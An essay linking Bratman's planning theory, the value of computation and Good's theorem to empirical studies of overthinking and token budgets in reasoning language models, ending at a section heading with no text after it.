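# What overthinking and test-time compute budgets show about the costs of reopening decisions

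## Why an agent might leave a decision closed

Test-time compute is the computation an AI model uses while answering a question, rather than during training. Since late 2024, the large AI companies have sold language models that use much of it to write a long chain of thought before they answer. The extra thinking often improves the answer, but sometimes it adds nothing, and sometimes a model that had the right answer partway through ends with a wrong one. Researchers call both failures overthinking.

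Some decades before the research on overthinking in language models, philosophers of action argued that an agent should mostly avoid reopening its decisions, because deliberation uses up time and other resources the agent needs. The argument depends on that use of resources, since without it an agent might have no reason to leave a decision closed. Language models are relevant to the argument because experimenters can measure the resources their thinking uses, which nobody could do with much precision for a person making up her mind.

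### Intentions in the planning theory

The best-known account of why agents settle things in advance is the philosopher Michael Bratman's planning theory of intention, which he set out in a book (Bratman 1987). *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992) is shorter and contains most of the argument that matters here. Bratman treats intentions about the future as distinct states of mind and identifies them by how they affect the agent's later thinking. A standard approach at the time instead treated an intention as a combination of a desire and a belief, so that intending to fly home meant wanting to be home and believing that the flight would get you there.

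Bratman's example is a plan to fly back to San Francisco on Sunday evening. The plan is partial because it leaves open how he will get from the hotel to the airport. He must eventually fill that gap or the plan will fail, so the intention gives him a problem to solve. His other intentions limit the possible solutions. An afternoon limousine would get him to the airport, but he has also planned to meet an old friend that afternoon, so he never considers the limousine. A cab or a bus after the meeting would work, and he weighs speed and convenience against cost only for these two. Bratman calls this narrowing a filter of admissibility.

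The filter is useless if the agent constantly reconsiders the intentions behind it. Someone who asks at every step whether to go to San Francisco gets no help from having decided to go. Bratman therefore makes resistance to reconsideration part of what an intention is. By default, the agent leaves the matter closed unless a relevant belief or desire changes, and to some extent even when one does. But he must reconsider if he comes to believe that he cannot do what he intends. He must also reconsider if it is obvious to him that doing so would change the plan and be worth the effort, unless he has some special reason to distrust his own judgment.

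Bratman gives two reasons to form intentions ahead of time rather than decide at the moment of action. The first is that "we are not frictionless deliberators", meaning that our deliberation takes time and uses resources. Agents can fit only so much thinking into the moment of action, but by deciding in advance they can think on Tuesday about what to do on Sunday. The second is that intentions formed in advance help agents coordinate with other people and with themselves at other times. Bratman's spouse, for example, can arrange to meet him off the plane because he has settled which plane he will take.

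Only the resource answer depends on deliberation taking a lot of time and effort. Bratman's cases of coordination would still hold if it took much less. If you know that a friend seldom reopens a lunch appointment, you will be more willing to make one with her and to go out of your way to keep it. A person starting a book can justify early sacrifices to himself if he knows that he won't reconsider the project at every discouragement. The philosopher Edward McClennen argued that coordination brings benefits beyond saving time and effort on decisions. Bratman agrees, but the two disagree about how far coordination can bind an agent. Their test case is a puzzle about a reward for intending to drink a toxin.

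The friend at the restaurant suffers if you don't turn up, but she loses nothing if you spend the morning reconsidering and then arrive on time. Coordination is therefore a reason not to change your plans. It is a reason not to reconsider them only to the extent that reconsidering tends to end in a change, takes long enough to make you late, or makes others less willing to rely on you.

In *Rational Planning Agency*, Bratman (2017) later added a reason that has even less to do with resources. He had come to think that the practical benefits of being a planner do not fully explain why an agent should follow the norms of planning in a particular case. He therefore also appeals to self-governance, since an agent that keeps its plans consistent and reasonably stable meets some of the conditions for governing its own conduct over time. An agent that could deliberate without using time or effort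 could presumably care about self-governance too.

### Reopening a decision and revising it

Cariani's *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* uses an everyday case to distinguish reopening a decision from revising it. You plan a trip to New York to see a Broadway musical, and you have bought train tickets and booked a hotel. Then one of your favourite artists announces a show near Washington that same weekend. If you start deliberating again about where to go, you have reopened the decision (philosophers say "reconsidered" it). If you then choose the concert, you have also revised the decision, and you have to cancel the hotel and sell the theatre tickets so that the rest of your plans fit. If you think it over for an evening and go to New York as planned, you have reopened the decision without revising it. The deliberation takes up your evening in both cases.

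Bratman, Israel and Pollack, in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (1988), worked out what this means for an artificial agent, using the example of Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie arrives at a faulty terminal with a new picture tube, intending to replace the old one. If someone has merely turned the contrast down, reopening the decision is worthwhile, because turning a knob takes far less work than fitting a tube. Suppose instead that the old tube looks repairable. Weighing repair against replacement is complicated, and repair turns out to be slightly better, but not by enough to justify the effort of weighing them. Rosie would have done better to fit the new tube and go on to the next job. If the old tube is so worn that it would soon fail again even if repaired, Rosie deliberates, confirms the original plan, and gains nothing from the effort.

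In each of these cases, reopening the decision is worthwhile when *B* > *C*, where *B* is the benefit of switching from the original plan to whatever the agent would choose on reflection, and *C* is what the agent gives up by reflecting. *B* is large for the contrast knob, positive but smaller than *C* for the repairable tube, and zero where deliberation confirms the plan. *C* can be larger than it looks, because agents make other plans that depend on an intention. To reconsider the Sunday flight, Bratman would also have to work out how to carry out each alternative and check it against the arrangements he has already made around the flight.

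Bratman therefore makes it central to his theory that a person can reasonably carry out an intention even if she would reasonably have dropped it had she stopped to think about it. In lecture notes from a 2009 course on MIT OpenCourseWare, the same distinction applies to resolutions. A person who never reconsiders a resolution need not be irrational, even if reconsidering would have led her to revise it, but she is irrational if she reconsiders, concludes that it would be rational to revise, and then does not.

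If *C* is zero, even a slight improvement justifies the thinking, and reconsidering a plan only to confirm it uses no resources. An agent could then reopen every decision all the time without wasting resources.

That conclusion depends on an unstated assumption that thinking again never makes the decision worse. Bratman's classification omits cases where reconsideration replaces a good plan with a bad one, because he counts only the changes that an agent would reasonably make. Such a change is a real possibility for language models, and cheaper computing alone would not prevent it.

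### What happens when deliberation gets cheap

The people who built this theory into machines saw early that it depends on agents having limited resources. Bratman and colleagues allow that an idealized agent with unlimited resources could perhaps work out at every instant which available action has the highest expected utility (the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities). Such an agent would not need plans to limit its reasoning. Roy (2005) takes a similar view in *What does Game Theory have to do with Plans?* Roy thinks that, for ideal agents, game theory's concept of a strategy, a complete rule for what to do in every situation that could arise, covers what philosophers want from plans. Plans and intentions become useful as separate concepts when agents are cognitively bounded, because for them even setting up the decision problem is a large part of the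 work.

Bratman, Israel and Pollack proposed a design in which an agent filters options before deliberating about them, because filtering takes much less computation. Options that conflict with existing plans do not reach deliberation unless they set off a reopening trigger, a quick test for whether the matter deserves another look. In *Introducing the Tileworld*, Pollack and Ringuette (1990) tested a version of this design in a simulated world. They noted that if deliberation is extremely simple, "it may be redundant to posit separate deliberation and filtering ..." (quoted in Cariani).

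Cariani puts the challenge more generally. An agent whose computing capacity is effectively unbounded, or unbounded relative to the task, does not need two layers, because it could always deliberate from scratch among all its options. Capacity is unbounded relative to a task when the agent is powerful enough that deliberating about the task is trivial, and each improvement in hardware or software makes this true of more tasks.

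Cariani replies that the challenge looks general only if we take a narrow view of planning. His examples are choosing a topic of conversation and judging when to change it, and planning how to finish a half-written script. These decisions are open-ended, and he doubts that brute computing capacity can drive them.

This seems right, but it establishes only that some deliberation has no natural stopping point, not that one more round would use a lot of resources compared with what is at stake. A planner with a thousand times today's computing power might still never finish thinking about the script, yet need only a tiny share of that power for another hour's worth of thought. Whether saving resources is still a good reason for a given agent to leave a decision closed on a given task is an empirical question, and Cariani offers no figures for it.

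Bratman and colleagues describe an agent as resource-bounded when it cannot perform arbitrarily large computations in constant time. While the agent deliberates, the world can change in ways that undermine its assumptions. Cheaper computing helps with this only if the agent also thinks faster relative to the pace of those changes.

### Thinking that can be counted

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers. Like other language models, it produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The tokens it writes before its answer are called thinking tokens. Each one requires a pass through the network, so longer thinking takes more computation and, on the same hardware, more time. Companies that sell access to these models generally charge for thinking tokens as they do for answer tokens.

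Users have some control over how much a model thinks. A token budget limits how many tokens a model may use on a task. Many models also have effort settings, such as low, medium and high, which tend to shorten or lengthen the thinking without fixing the number of tokens. Experimenters who can run a model themselves have finer control. They can stop the chain of thought at any point, insert the marker that normally ends it, and make the model answer from what it has written so far. They can also extend the chain of thought by suppressing the end marker when the model is about to stop and adding a word that prompts it to continue.

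This makes it possible to estimate things that Bratman could only describe. An experimenter can stop a model after a thousand thinking tokens on each of a large set of problems and count how many of its answers are correct. The share of correct answers estimates the stop-now accuracy, the probability that the answer given at this point is right. She can then let the same chains of thought run to the end and count again to estimate the final accuracy. The difference between the two is how much accuracy the further thinking gained or lost. The tokens it used can be converted into money and seconds. Nobody can do this with a person, because one cannot halt a traveller halfway through deliberating about New York, get her answer, and then restart her a hundred times from exactly the same state of mind.

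Such results apply to the philosophical question by analogy: the answer a model would give now stands in for a settled decision, and further thinking stands in for reopening it. The analogy is loose, partly because an answer to a mathematics problem is closer to a belief than to an intention. The model has also built no other plans on its answer, so the measurements leave out the disruption to such plans, along with most of what Bratman says about coordination. In the usual experiment, the model receives no new information between its early and final answers, whereas Bratman mostly discusses agents whose beliefs have changed.

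The analogy is weakest in treating the model's decision as "settled". When an experimenter cuts a chain of thought short and forces an answer, the model may not have reached its own answer yet. In that case, further thinking would have been part of its first deliberation. The analogy fits better when a model has already written down an answer and keeps checking it or looking for alternatives. It fits better still when a model has begun to act on a plan in a multi-step task, because changing the plan can then waste work already done.

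## When another step of thought is worth its cost

Bratman's test, *B* > *C*, uses quantities that an agent learns only by reflecting. Before Rosie weighs repair against replacement, she cannot know that repair is only slightly better. To decide whether to start thinking, she needs an estimate she can make beforehand. In 1991, the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald gave the standard estimate, which they called the value of computation.

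### The value of a computation

De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, restate the definition. An agent has a belief state *b*, which determines how much utility it expects from each action *a* open to it. A computation *c* is a step of thinking that replaces *b* with a new belief state *b′*. The agent does not know in advance which *b′* it will reach, only how probable each one is. The computation also has a cost, usually in time or energy, which the formula puts in the same units as utility:

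VOC(*c*, *b*) = E[ max over *a′* of E(U(*a′*) | *b′*) − max over *a* of E(U(*a*) | *b*) ] − cost(*c*)

The expression inside the outer brackets is the expected utility of the best action after thinking, minus that of the best action before. The outer E averages this difference over all the belief states the computation might lead to. The agent should perform the computation with the highest value. If no computation has a positive value, the agent should stop thinking and act.

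*Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent that has to predict whether a stock will go up or down. It gains 1 if it is right and loses 1 if it is wrong. Each round of thinking subtracts λ from its reward and produces one piece of evidence for "up" or "down", which may be misleading. If the agent starts with no idea which way the evidence tends to point (a uniform prior) and guesses at once, its expected reward is 0. One piece of evidence raises its chance of being right to 2/3 and its expected reward, before subtracting λ, to 1/3, so the first round is worthwhile if λ is below 1/3.

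A second round of thinking does not raise the expected reward by itself, but it can be worthwhile if the agent is prepared to take a third. If the second piece of evidence agrees with the first, the agent makes the same prediction as before. If it disagrees, the evidence is evenly split and the agent may as well keep its prediction. Averaged over both cases, the expected reward is still 1/3, so an agent that looks only one step ahead would stop after the first round, however small the penalty for thinking. If the agent instead plans to take a third piece of evidence whenever the second produces a tie, its expected reward rises to 0.4. This plan uses 4/3 extra rounds on average, so it is worthwhile whenever each round reduces the reward by less than 0.05.

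For this reason, Callaway and colleagues also count the later computations that a step leads to and their costs. Calculating this exactly is usually intractable, so they trained an approximate rule that also uses the value of perfect information. On the prediction problem, it scored about 20% better on average than the one-step rule, across the computation costs at which more than one round was optimal. Similarly, a full review of a settled decision might be worthwhile even if each further look seems pointless because it couldn't overturn the decision on its own.

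De Sabbata and colleagues apply the idea to language models by treating each token as a computation. The benefit of a chain of thought is how much it raises the log probability the model gives the correct answer, and the cost is proportional to the number of tokens. Models trained on this measure wrote 23% to 32% fewer tokens, and were generally more accurate, than models trained only on whether their answers were correct. But calculating the benefit requires the correct answer, which people usually don't know when they use a model.

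### Stopping now or continuing to the end

Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, give a version for a single chain of thought, which they also tested on small models solving mathematics problems. At any point in the chain, let π be the stop-now accuracy and Φ the final accuracy. (They call π the "commitment" and Φ the "verdict".) Continuing means that the model follows a fixed procedure, writing until it answers or reaches its token budget. The value of continuing is then

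Φ − π − λE[*K*]

where *K* is the further computation the model will use, E[*K*] is its expected amount, and λ is the price of a unit of it. The model should continue if the result is positive and stop if it is negative.

This is simpler than the value of computation because it compares only two options, stopping now and continuing to the end. Zhou and colleagues prove that Φ − π equals the sum of the expected changes in stop-now accuracy at all later steps, so gains at some steps can offset losses at others. A chain's stop-now accuracy might rise for two more paragraphs and then fall by more than it rose. Continuing to the end would then have a negative value, even though the best choice would be to write the two paragraphs and stop.

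Deciding whether to stop a chain requires estimating the accuracy of both its current answer and its final answer. Zhou and colleagues imagine two chains that each have a 50% chance of ending with the right answer. The current answer has a 75% chance of being right in the first chain and a 25% chance in the second, so stopping now gains 25 percentage points in the first and loses 25 in the second. A perfect forecast of final accuracy would be 50% for both chains and wouldn't help choose which one to stop. Researchers often train probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal state) to predict whether a chain will end correctly, but such a probe estimates only Φ.

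Tracking the forecast over time would not help either, because an accurate forecast already accounts for whatever the remaining thinking will do, good or bad. If someone could predict that it would fall from 50% to 40% at the next step, it should have been 40% already. The forecast Φ is therefore a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value. It can stay at 50% whether a chain is losing a good answer or finding one.

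Using dollar costs in the formula requires a dollar value for a right answer. Suppose π is 0.80, Φ is 0.83, and further thinking costs 10 cents. If a right answer is worth *V* dollars more than a wrong one, continuing gains 0.03 × *V* on average, which exceeds 10 cents only if *V* is more than about $3.33. The model should therefore stop if *V* is 50 cents, but if *V* is $1,000, it would spend 10 cents to gain an average of $30. *V* does not appear in the formula because λ is a price in units of accuracy, so a cost of 10 cents enters as 0.10/*V*. The 10 cents should cover everything given up by thinking, including any harm from delay and other uses of the same hardware.

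If computing became ten times cheaper, the threshold in this example would fall to about 33 cents. If Φ were 0.80, the same as π, no value of *V* would make continuing worthwhile. If Φ were 0.77, the model should stop even if computing were free, and the loss from continuing would grow with the value of a right answer.

### Good's theorem

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a coherent agent can never expect to do worse by gathering free evidence before it decides. An agent is coherent in this sense if it has consistent probabilities, updates them by conditionalization (the standard rule for learning from evidence), and chooses the act with the highest expected utility.

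Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out the proof, and also traces earlier versions of the idea to Frank Ramsey, to Leonard Savage and to the Polish logician of his title. The agent can choose an act now, or first run a free experiment and then choose. Let *f*(*j*, *k*) be what act *j* contributes to expected utility through the cases in which the experiment has result *k*. An agent that chooses now must pick one act for all possible results, so the best it can expect is

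max over *j* of [ sum over *k* of *f*(*j*, *k*) ]

An agent that waits can pick the best act for each result separately, and expects

sum over *k* of [ max over *j* of *f*(*j*, *k*) ]

The second amount is never smaller than the first, because the agent could always ignore the result and do what it would have done anyway. The two are equal only if the same act is best whatever the result, so the experiment could not have improved the choice.

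Suppose an agent must answer a yes-or-no question and gives "yes" a probability of 0.6. A free experiment will move this probability to 0.9 or 0.3, with equal chances. The average of the two is still 0.6, so the agent does not expect to become more or less confident in "yes". If it answers now, it has a 60% chance of being right. If it waits, it will either say "yes" with a 90% chance of being right or "no" with a 70% chance, which averages 80%. Zhou and colleagues likewise point out that the probability of a fixed claim can have no expected change while answers based on it become more accurate.

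The agent still switches from a correct "yes" to an incorrect "no" in 15% of cases, but it switches from an incorrect "yes" to a correct "no" in 35%. Good's theorem applies to the average over all these cases, so a change from a right answer to a wrong one in a single chain of thought doesn't prove that the reasoning was bad.

In *The Value of Knowledge*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms spells out the proof's assumptions. One is that the experiment doesn't change the world. This fails in an Abbott and Costello film, where Costello has to keep a match dry for later but lights it to make sure it works, which uses it up. Another is that the agent is certain it will learn and choose well afterwards. Skyrms's counterexample is a prisoner who expects a parasite in his brain to make him believe the opposite of whatever the experiment shows. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists dynamic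 consistency among the theorem's conditions, which roughly means that the agent will later carry out the plan it now thinks best.

The result also depends on the theory of belief and choice. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended it to evidence that the agent is not certain of. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the result fails in some theories that allow imprecise probabilities. It also fails in evidential decision theory, where an agent may turn down free information because of what its own later choice would indicate about the world. Good himself claimed to have justified making an observation only "provided that the cost is negligible".

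### Thinking without new evidence

Good's theorem is about an agent who learns something from outside. Taken literally, it doesn't apply to a model that keeps working on a mathematics problem without tools, or to a traveller lying awake over a choice she has already made, because neither receives any outside information.

Standard decision theory assumes that an agent already knows everything that follows logically from its beliefs. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (2013) considers someone who could in principle calculate the combination of a lock from what he knows, though with a great deal of work, and asks what he should pay to be told the first 20 digits. On the standard account, as *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014) notes, the answer seems to be nothing, because the digits are not new information to him. They become valuable only when the theory takes the effort of computation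 into account. A standard agent never needs to think, because for it Φ always equals π, and any time or effort that thinking takes is a reason to stop. Real reasoners gain from thinking because they have not already worked out everything their beliefs imply.

Skyrms shows that the theorem can hold without outside evidence if the agent trusts the probabilities she will reach by thinking, a requirement he calls condition M. Supposing that she will give a claim a probability of 0.9 after thinking, her present probability for it, given that supposition, must also be 0.9. The same applies to every other probability she might reach. Her present probability is then the average of her possible later ones, as it was for the agent who moved from 0.6 to 0.9 or 0.3. The proof assumes nothing else about how her probability changes, so it covers an insight she has while lying awake as well as the result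 of an experiment.

Ulysses does not meet the condition. He expects that hearing the sirens will make him stop believing the rocks are dangerous, and he knows now that the rocks will be just as dangerous then. So he has good reason to avoid the song, or at least to be tied up so that he can't act on what he comes to believe. A reasoner that expects to talk itself out of good answers is in a similar position, except that its own thinking would mislead it.

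Skyrms adds that deliberation as a whole must satisfy these conditions. Suppose an agent can always get more free information and postpone its choice. Each postponement looks harmless by Good's theorem, but an agent that always postpones will never act. The chance of never deciding is a drawback of deliberating, and a time limit with a default choice is one way to remove it. A language model faces a small version of this problem when it reaches its token budget before writing an answer.

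So the theorem applies to thinking only if the reasoner is right to trust its later beliefs. Even then, it covers only what the reasoner expects based on its own beliefs. A model might wrongly expect its thinking to be reliable, choose to continue, and lose accuracy on average. This would not contradict Good or Skyrms, because their results do not guarantee that any actual model satisfies condition M.

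### A defect or a price

For a reasoner that does satisfy these conditions, and whose probabilities match how often it is actually right, free thinking never lowers expected accuracy. If Φ is below π, then, something is wrong with the reasoner. It may be too easily persuaded by a bad argument for switching, or it may lose track of the good argument it had before. Either is a defect that better training could in principle remove. (Running out of tokens can also push Φ below π, but that is a fault of the budget and may not reflect on the reasoning.)

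A loss of accuracy is evidence of a defect only if the researcher averages over all the cases that the agent could not tell apart at the time. In the yes-or-no example, suppose she looks only at cases where "yes" is correct. The agent's first answer is right in all of them. After the experiment it has switched to "no" in a quarter of them, so its accuracy appears to fall from 100% to 75%, even though it reasoned perfectly. The drop appears because she left out every case in which the agent corrected a mistake.

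The term λE[*K*] is different because it applies even to a flawless reasoner. λ is above zero as long as computation takes time or has other uses. Better reasoning might reduce *K* by requiring fewer steps, and cheaper hardware reduces λ, but further thinking still adds to the term.

An agent can therefore have two different reasons to leave a decision closed. If its reasoning has a defect, it may distrust what it would conclude on reopening the question. Bratman allowed for this special case by excepting agents with a reason to doubt their own judgment. This reason gets stronger as the stakes rise, because there is more to lose from a bad revision, and it disappears if the agent becomes a better reasoner. If the only obstacle is the resources that further thinking would use, the agent trusts that thinking but doesn't expect enough benefit from it. This second reason gets weaker as the stakes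 rise, unless Φ equals π. In that case further thinking gains nothing at any stakes, so the agent is justified in stopping even if continuing would use very few resources.

The same difference limits what early stopping can do for a model. Zhou and colleagues show that if no step of a chain is expected to make the current answer worse, a rule for stopping early can save computation but cannot raise accuracy under the same procedure.

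## Thinking that continues after the answer is reached

Researchers call it verbose overthinking when a model has in effect answered the question but keeps writing. The chain's stop-now accuracy already equals its final accuracy, so the extra text uses tokens without making the answer better or worse. This resembles an agent that keeps reopening a decision only to confirm it, as Rosie did with the worn-out picture tube.

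### Counting repeated solutions

In *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) asked QwQ-32B-Preview, an early open reasoning model, for the sum of 2 and 3. It gave the correct answer within 39 tokens and then wrote another 862, in which it reached the answer 12 more times. It broke the addition into smaller steps, counted objects, checked the sum by subtraction, and converted the numbers into binary and Roman numerals. Chen and colleagues counted only 7 distinct strategies among the 13 solutions.

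To find out how common this was, they gave QwQ and another reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, three sets of math problems, ranging from elementary-school word problems to high-school competition questions. A separate language model split each response into solutions, meaning stretches of text that each contain an explicit answer. On the easiest set, QwQ averaged 742 tokens per problem and DeepSeek-R1 averaged 845, against 166 for Llama-3.3-70B, an ordinary language model. The two reasoning models got about 97% of these problems right, and Llama got 95.6%. The extra tokens made much more difference on the competition set, where QwQ averaged 2,408 tokens and 93.0% accuracy, against Llama's 553 tokens and 75.4%.

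Both reasoning models used more tokens on harder problems but wrote more separate solutions to easier ones. QwQ averaged 3.7 solutions on the two easiest levels of the competition set and 3.0 on the two hardest. Among responses that contained a correct answer, the first solution was correct more than 92% of the time. On the easiest set, QwQ's responses averaged 742 tokens, of which the first solution took up 287.

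These counts depend on answers that the model writes out. A model might be able to answer correctly before it writes an answer, and counting solutions would miss any surplus thinking in between. An experimenter has to interrupt the model to find that earlier point.

### Forcing an answer partway through

The experimenter lets the model finish its chain of thought, then splits the chain into pieces, such as sentences. She makes the model answer given none of the chain, then only the first sentence, then the first two, and so on to the end. She can compare each of these answers with the model's final one.

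Suppose a chain has eight sentences and the question has four options. Before any thinking the model answers C. After each sentence in turn it answers C, B, C, D, D, D, D, D. Researchers disagree about where in such a list the model reaches its answer:

- Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, look for the last change. Here the answer settles on D after the fourth sentence, so the last four sentences are surplus.
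- Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, look for the first correct answer. If D is correct, they also pick the fourth sentence, and they call the rest verbose overthinking because the model still ends with D. If C is correct, the model had the answer before it began to think and later lost it, which they call harmful overthinking.
- Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, sample 16 answers at each cut and look for the earliest cut with the highest share of correct ones. Their overthinking ratio is the share of the chain's thinking tokens that come after this point. If a chain of 10,000 tokens first reaches its highest accuracy after 3,000, the ratio is 70%.

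Each method has a weakness. The model's last change of answer may be to a wrong one. The first correct answer may be a lucky guess, because a model that wavers between four options will probably give the right one at some point if asked after every line. Caldarella and colleagues also compare only the first correct answer with the final one, so they count a chain that goes from right to wrong and back to right as verbose, even though the thinking that recovered the answer was useful.

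A different problem with the overthinking ratio is that it is 100% for any chain that never produces a correct answer, because the chain's accuracy is zero throughout and so is already at its highest before the first token. The ratio also depends on how many answers the experimenter samples at each cut. Guan and colleagues calculate that their average ratio would have been 74.7% with 4 answers per cut, rather than the 64.3% they found with 16. With more than 16, it might be lower still.

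### How early answers settle

Datta and colleagues made four Qwen3 models (4 to 30 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, at medium and high effort, give an answer after every sentence of reasoning. The models answered multiple-choice questions and mathematics problems with short numerical answers, wrote search queries, and chose which software tool to use. The table gives the range across models for each task.

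| Task | Chains whose answer never changes | Short-lived changes per chain | Share of thinking tokens after the last change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 50–68% | 1.0–2.3 | 35–47% |
| Numerical answer | 8–31% | 3.4–5.8 | 25–51% |
| Search query | 54–88% | 0.1–0.4 | 16–65% |
| Choice of tool | 87–99% | 0.0–0.4 | 24–53% |

The models almost always ended with the tool they would have picked without thinking, and tool choice is the closest of these tasks to an agent's decision about what to do. But most chains of thought on the numerical problems changed the answer, so we can't conclude that these models generally decide before they think.

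The last column seems to cover only chains in which the answer changed at least once. Under Datta and colleagues' definition, a chain whose answer never changes is entirely surplus. Qwen3-4B's tool choice never changed in 98% of chains, yet its reported surplus is 41%. Including the unchanged chains would raise that figure.

Their headline figures are that Qwen3-4B changes its answer on only 32% of questions and writes another 760 tokens after the last change. Both figures appear to come from smoothed data, in which a new answer counts only if it lasts several sentences. In the raw data, with the four tasks weighted equally, the model changes its answer on about 43% of questions and writes about 550 more tokens after the last change.

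The smoothing removes changes that last no more than a few sentences before the model returns to its earlier answer. Datta and colleagues report roughly three of these per chain on the multiple-choice and numerical tasks, and treat them as noise. The model may really be switching answers and then switching back. But an interruption may also come halfway through a calculation, or while the model is trying out an option it will reject, and the forced answer is then closer to a guess.

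Answers also settled before the end on harder tests. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, 46% of the thinking tokens came after the last change of answer. The share was only 16% on the 2026 AIME, an American mathematics competition, though that figure comes from just 30 problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, it was 50%, but only 5% of the answers were correct. In most of those chains, the model settled on a wrong answer and did not change it during the remaining half of its thinking. A good way to check the answer would have been very useful in those cases.

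The gap looks larger when researchers measure from the first correct answer. Caldarella and colleagues found that Qwen3 wrote an average of 373 lines on problems from the 2025 AIME, but needed only about 30 to answer correctly when forced to. On GPQA the figures were 126 and 29. They also tested five models that reason about images. After first reaching the right answer, the model with the least excess wrote about 5 unnecessary lines per question, and the one with the most wrote at least 15.

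Guan and colleagues ran a much larger experiment, with 16 chains from each of six models on each of 963 questions. The average overthinking ratio was 64.3%. It was highest, at 78.8%, on MATH500, the competition set that Chen and colleagues had used. It was 61.4% on GPQA Diamond, 59.9% on LiveCodeBench (programming problems) and 57.2% on AIME problems from 2024 to 2026.

Overthinking ratios varied more between models than between tests, from 41.1% for GPT-OSS-20B to 74.4% for Qwen3-30B. On MATH500, GPT-OSS-20B had a ratio of 45%, averaged 1,400 thinking tokens and got 93.6% of the problems right. Qwen3-30B had a ratio of 92%, averaged 4,716 tokens and got 96.0% right.

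### Checking, repetition or insurance

Much of the surplus text repeats earlier reasoning. In the responses that Chen and colleagues studied, the second solution often checked the first by the same method, the third tended to try something new, and later ones increasingly repeated what came before. Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Know When to Stop*, searched a 4-billion-parameter model's reasoning chains for repetition, hedging ("wait, no"), abandoned approaches, contradictions and repeated calculations. They describe models that derive the same correct answer several times before moving away from it. Citing other work, they say that recalculating a number to confirm it rarely catches an error.

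In their own data, wrong chains contained more recalculation than correct chains of similar length. This suggests that the extra checking was not enough to fix what was wrong. It doesn't show that recalculating causes mistakes, because a model may both recalculate more and fail more often on problems that are hard for it.

A check that only confirms an answer can still be worthwhile, though, if checking helps on average across all the cases the model could not tell apart beforehand. The measurements above are all made in hindsight, so they count a check as surplus if it turned out to be unnecessary, even if it was reasonable when the model made it.

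The figures from Chen and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how many extra tokens QwQ uses on easy problems for each answer it corrects by continuing to think. On the easiest set, it wrote about 455 tokens after its first solution. Among the responses that contained a correct answer, fewer than 8% first reached it in a later solution. QwQ therefore used more than about 5,700 extra tokens for each answer corrected this way, nearly eight times the length of a whole response. That much checking might be worthwhile for a calculation in a bridge design, but not for most elementary-school arithmetic.

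Thinking helps more on hard questions. In *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025), models that answered without a separate stage of thinking got 81% to 97% of an easy set right but only 4% to 32% of a hard one. Guan and colleagues found that going from no thinking to full thinking raised their six models' average score from 69% to 95% on MATH500 and from 13% to 67% on AIME problems. But these results compare thinking with not thinking at all, so they don't show that it helps to continue once a model has settled on an answer.

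Changes in accuracy between successive points where the reasoning is cut off give better evidence of whether late checking helps. Guan and colleagues found that early in a chain, rises in accuracy were more common than falls. Later on, most steps left accuracy unchanged, and in some stretches falls outnumbered rises. If that is typical, late checking does little to protect these models from error, because it loses correct answers about as often as it recovers them. An average could still hide a small group of questions on which late checking helps a lot.

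Surplus thinking might also make a model more confident without changing its answer. For multiple-choice questions, Datta and colleagues recorded only the most probable option at each point, so they would have seen no change if a chain raised that option's probability from 40% to 95%. That difference matters a lot to an agent deciding whether to act or ask for help. Sampling 16 answers at each cut detects such a gain when the option is correct, because the share of correct answers rises with the option's probability.

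### Knowing that a question is easy

Models seem to have some information in advance about which questions are easy, which weakens the defense that they think at length about easy questions because they cannot identify them. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025) reports that QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 wrote more and switched between approaches more often as competition problems got harder, and takes this to mean that the models adjust to difficulty. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because harder problems have longer solutions and a model could write more on them without judging their difficulty.

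Even perfect knowledge of a question would still leave some surplus thinking, because a lot of the surplus depends on how a particular chain goes, which nobody can know before it starts. Guan and colleagues used the answer key to calculate the smallest token budget that would match the accuracy of full thinking. That budget is 71% of the original if the only choice for each question is between no thinking and full thinking, 35% with the best token limit for each question, and 14% with the best stopping point for each chain. These figures are idealized, and the last one in particular benefits from picking out lucky samples. Two chains by the same model on the same question differ in their overthinking ratios by an average of 20 percentage points.

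The defence therefore justifies starting to think more than it justifies continuing. QwQ may not have been able to predict that 2 + 3 would be easy, but it had written down the answer after 39 tokens, and the initial uncertainty doesn't justify deriving it 12 more times. At that point, whether to continue should have depended on how likely the answer was to change. Datta and colleagues found that a small probe of the model's internal state can partly predict this, so some of the relevant information is available while the model is thinking.

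### Which models the evidence covers

None of these experiments includes a frontier model from 2026. The largest model studied is DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, and Chen and colleagues only split up its finished responses. Datta and colleagues and Guan and colleagues forced answers from open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Forcing answers requires control over the chain of thought, which outside researchers usually lack for the leading commercial models. The tasks are also narrow, and *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) notes that earlier research on overthinking dealt mostly with science and mathematics.

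Within the range of model sizes that Guan and colleagues tested, overthinking ratios did not consistently fall as models got larger. Three models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output had average ratios of 67% at 7 billion parameters, 65% at 14 billion and 69% at 32 billion. The two Qwen3 models had ratios of 71% at 4 billion and 74% at 30 billion.

Training and settings seem to matter more. GPT-OSS-20B had a much lower ratio than models of similar size. Datta and colleagues found that, on multiple-choice questions, it wrote 584 surplus tokens after its last change of answer at high effort and 284 at medium. Chen and colleagues trained QwQ on more concise versions of its own responses, which cut its tokens on MATH500 by 48.6% without lowering its accuracy.

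## Whether further thinking loses correct answers

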